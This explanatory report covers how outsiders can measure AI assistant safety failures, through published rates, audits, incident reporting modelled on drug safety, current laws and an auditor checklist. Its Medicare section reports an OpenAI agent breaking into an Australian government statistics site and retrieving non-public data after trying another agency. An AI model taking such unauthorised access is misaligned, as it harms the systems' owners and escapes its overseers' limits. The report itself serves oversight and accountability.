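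Regularly published figures are useful only if readers can compare them. Suppose a developer reports that 0.15% of users showed suicidal intent in spring and 0.10% in summer, but it narrowed its definition in between. If the old definition still gives 0.15% in summer, the reported drop comes entirely from the new definition. A developer that changes a definition should therefore publish at least one quarter's results under both versions. It should also publish the number of users and relevant conversations behind each rate.

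Users can donate copies of their own chats to researchers, so this evidence doesn't depend on the developer's choices. People in four countries did this for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health advice. Donated chats contain the replies people received, including what the assistant already knew about them. But donors choose whether to take part, which can bias the sample. If an assistant has badly failed 2% of its users, and those users are half as likely as others to donate, only about 1% of donors will be people it failed. A support group for people harmed by chatbots will instead overrepresent such failures. Public collections such as WildChat, whose contributors knew that others would read their chats, probably contain few of their most private conversations.

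Test accounts let outsiders examine the whole product without the company's help. An evaluator could send the same 300 messages every month and notice if an unannounced update made the replies worse. But a new account has no real history, which may affect features such as alerts to parents. The company can also close the accounts if its terms forbid this kind of testing.

### Audits and government testing

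In a confidential audit, an outside auditor works within the developer's systems and publishes totals without releasing anyone's messages. This is the best way to check how often a safeguard fails in real use. Suppose the developer reports that its safeguard fails in 0.5% of relevant conversations. The auditor draws 1,000 of those conversations at random, has clinicians grade the replies and finds 15 failures. If the reported rate were right, the auditor would expect five, and the chance of finding 15 or more would be less than 1 in 4,000. The auditor has to draw the sample from the complete logs, because a developer that supplies the 1,000 conversations can leave out the worst ones.

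Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which examines what a system produces, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation builds and runs it. Their method includes interviews with everyone from company leaders to users, and a scoring guide for each stage of the work. Interviews can uncover problems that a sample of replies would miss, such as urgent alerts going unread on Sundays. Kim and colleagues have tried the method on a tool that labels business documents and one that allocates housing assistance, and have interviewed six experts about it. These first trials are encouraging, but neither system was a chatbot with millions of users.

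An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the auditor. Publishing the contract would help, particularly the parts on who chose the sample and whether the developer could block the findings. The supply of qualified auditors is another constraint. Kim and colleagues say standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are only beginning to develop.

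Governments can get access that companies refuse to others. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models before release. Such tests mostly cover severe misuse and use the testers' own prompts, so they provide little evidence about how an assistant treats a distressed user. Governments also hold hospital and death records. If users agreed to let researchers link these records to their chats, they could provide the impact data that developers lack.

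A government can also require companies to give researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers use data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act covers an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates it as one of these platforms or search engines.

### Why developers withhold data

Developers have some good reasons for keeping data private. A transcript can identify a user even if it doesn't include their name. A detailed description of a filter can help someone get around it, and information about how a model works may be valuable to competitors. Some business contracts also forbid storing conversations.

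These reasons mostly apply to transcripts and technical details. The total number of failures identifies nobody and reveals little about the filter. A breakdown by language could show attackers where the filter is weakest, but the developer can give it to an auditor instead of publishing it.

Companies also have a self-interested reason not to publish, because honest figures can hurt them. OpenAI has published figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids being associated with such a number. Lawyers can also quote a published failure rate in court. A single company gains little by going first, so the problem is hard to solve without a rule requiring every large developer to publish the same types of figures.

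### Incident reporting and the example of medicines

Statistics and audits work best for failures that someone already knows how to count, but incident reports can reveal other failures too. Drug regulators have relied on such reports for decades because trials are too small to find rare side effects. If a drug kills one patient in 20,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 3,000 people given it in a trial will die from it.

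After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions to it. In the United States, a manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a report within 15 days if a reaction is serious, such as a death or a hospital stay, and is not listed on the drug's label. The report needs an identifiable patient, someone who reported the case, a suspected drug and a reaction, but it doesn't need proof that the drug caused the reaction.

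A similar rule for assistants might require a report whenever a developer learns of a death, a hospital admission or a violent act that its product may have contributed to. The report would need the date, the model version and the settings, because the developer may have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates. Support staff would also need training to recognise such cases, which OpenAI's staff failed to do when Allan Brooks wrote to them.

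Counts of reports can mislead without the number of users. Suppose investigators receive 60 reports of delusions from an assistant with 100 million users and 30 from an app with 5 million. The app has half as many reports but ten times as many per user. Trends can mislead for the same reason. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If the number of AI users doubled over that year, incidents per user fell by about 22%. Williams and Scurrell consider the totals severe underestimates, and changes in the share of incidents that go unreported could also alter the trend.

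When nobody knows the number of users, drug regulators can look for a complaint that is unusually common among the reports about one product. If $a$ of a product's reports concern the complaint and $b$ do not, and the figures for all other products are $c$ and $d$, the proportional reporting ratio is

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}.$$

If 40 of 200 reports about one assistant concern delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 about the others, the ratio is 0.20/0.05, or 4. This is a signal, or a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the assistant's users have four times the risk, because a widely reported lawsuit, for example, could have prompted more of them to report delusions.

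Investigators then follow up the signal:

1. They remove duplicates and read each case, checking whether the symptoms began after heavy use and eased when the person stopped.
2. They look for other explanations, such as news coverage, a new drug or an earlier illness.
3. They compare rates in groups of known size, for example users of two versions of the same assistant.
4. If the link holds up, the developer changes the product or warns users, and investigators check whether new cases become rarer.

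Assistants lack most of this system. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care, so none has the monitoring duties that would come with authorisation. Even among AI-based tools registered with the FDA, only 9% have a plan for surveillance after release, according to a finding cited by Williams and Scurrell.

### The Medicare breach

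News of even a serious incident can take months to reach the people it affects. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages, which the government later gave to parliament, to reconstruct what happened after the break-in.

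| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the site | 88 |
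| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took another four weeks to send an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public. The company told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better.

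A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If a 15-day limit had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August. But about two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't affect that period, and it could discourage a company from looking for incidents. A better rule would also require developers to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals, and to report both the date of an incident and the date they found it.

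The government also lost time because the news took nine days to get from the public inbox to the prime minister's office. Developers and governments could avoid such delays by each naming a contact who answers at any hour and testing the arrangement with occasional drills.

In November, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models by the country's AI Safety Institute. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people to do these checks would come from. The plan was a response to a hacked website, and its reporting duty would not obviously cover a chatbot that reinforces someone's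 delusions.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on advanced AI address disasters, but the harms assistants already cause tend to affect one person at a time.

| Law | Main duty to report or audit | Everyday harm to users | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days | No | Catastrophes only |
| California, SB 243 | Publish a suicide protocol and count crisis referrals | Yes, for companion chatbots | No |
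| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No | Catastrophes only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo yearly independent audits, from 2028 | No | Catastrophes only |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Monitor models after release and report serious incidents | Deaths and serious harm | Partly |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the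 state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A chatbot could encourage a hundred suicides in separate conversations without meeting that definition of catastrophe. The law does count a single death or injury if it results from the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, but an ordinary bad reply involves neither. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify either, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI to evade monitoring.

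Outside researchers will learn little from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. The reporting form must include the date of the incident but need not include the date of its discovery, so even officials may be unable to calculate how long a developer took to notice. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. The reporting law protects staff who report catastrophic dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

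New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to the largest developers and focus on catastrophic risk. New York shortens the deadline for reports to 72 hours. Illinois adds the audits that California left out, which makes its law the most useful of the three for checking a company's claims. But these audits examine developers' plans for preventing catastrophes, so auditors have no reason to read conversations about problems such as eating disorders.

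The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) addresses everyday harm from companion chatbots. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so the law may also cover general assistants with memory.

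Its reporting rule is much weaker. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. A fall from 100,000 referrals to 80,000 could mean that users are less distressed, that the classifier is missing more distressed users, or that a fifth of users have left. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but it bars them from including the results in this report.

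An earlier draft of the California law would have produced better evidence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required regular independent audits and counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law contains none of these requirements. Neither version required operators to report both detections and referrals, and both are needed to calculate how often a detection leads to a referral. California has since passed further laws to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

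The EU's AI Act is broader because its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. Under the code, developers should also monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them.

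The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and to society as a whole. But the Code requires every signatory to assess only four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have more discretion over whether to study risks such as growing loneliness. The Act has separate monitoring rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but these rules don't cover most ordinary chatbot conversations.

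None of these laws requires a developer to publish how often its safeguards fail in ordinary use, so an auditor who wants that figure will usually have to negotiate for it.

### A checklist for auditors

A worrying answer doesn't prove that a safeguard is failing, but it does mean that the developer hasn't yet supported its claim.

| The developer's claim | Evidence to request | Answers that should worry an auditor |
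|---|---|---|
| "The safeguard meets our standard." | The written standard, its date, the contexts it covers and the tolerated failure rate | The company set the limit after seeing the results, or never set one |
| "It passed our tests." | The conversations, the grading guide, agreement between graders and the old model's score on the same test | Only the successful tests are available |
| "It works for everyone." | Conversations and failures for each language, age group and product, including business and contractor traffic | There is only a global average |
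| "It rarely fails in live use." | Access to complete logs, and the classifier's recall and specificity | The company chooses the sample, or reports an improvement without a starting rate |
| "We find users at risk." | Clinicians' readings of unflagged conversations, and cases that came to light in other ways | The company has checked only the cases it flagged |
| "We respond quickly." | Times from the first warning sign, including the slowest 5%, and the number of unread alerts | There is only an average, or the clock starts when a reviewer opens the case |
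| "Users are better off." | A trial with a comparison group that follows people who stop using the product | The evidence is thumbs-up ratings or time spent in the app |
| "Society is no worse off." | Surveys that include non-users, and a warning threshold set in advance | No single conversation broke the rules |
| "We report incidents promptly." | Dates of occurrence, discovery and notification for each incident, and how often staff search old logs | There have been no incidents, and nobody has looked for any |
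| "The safeguard is still in place." | A record of every change to the model and filters, with test results since the latest one | The results come from an earlier version |
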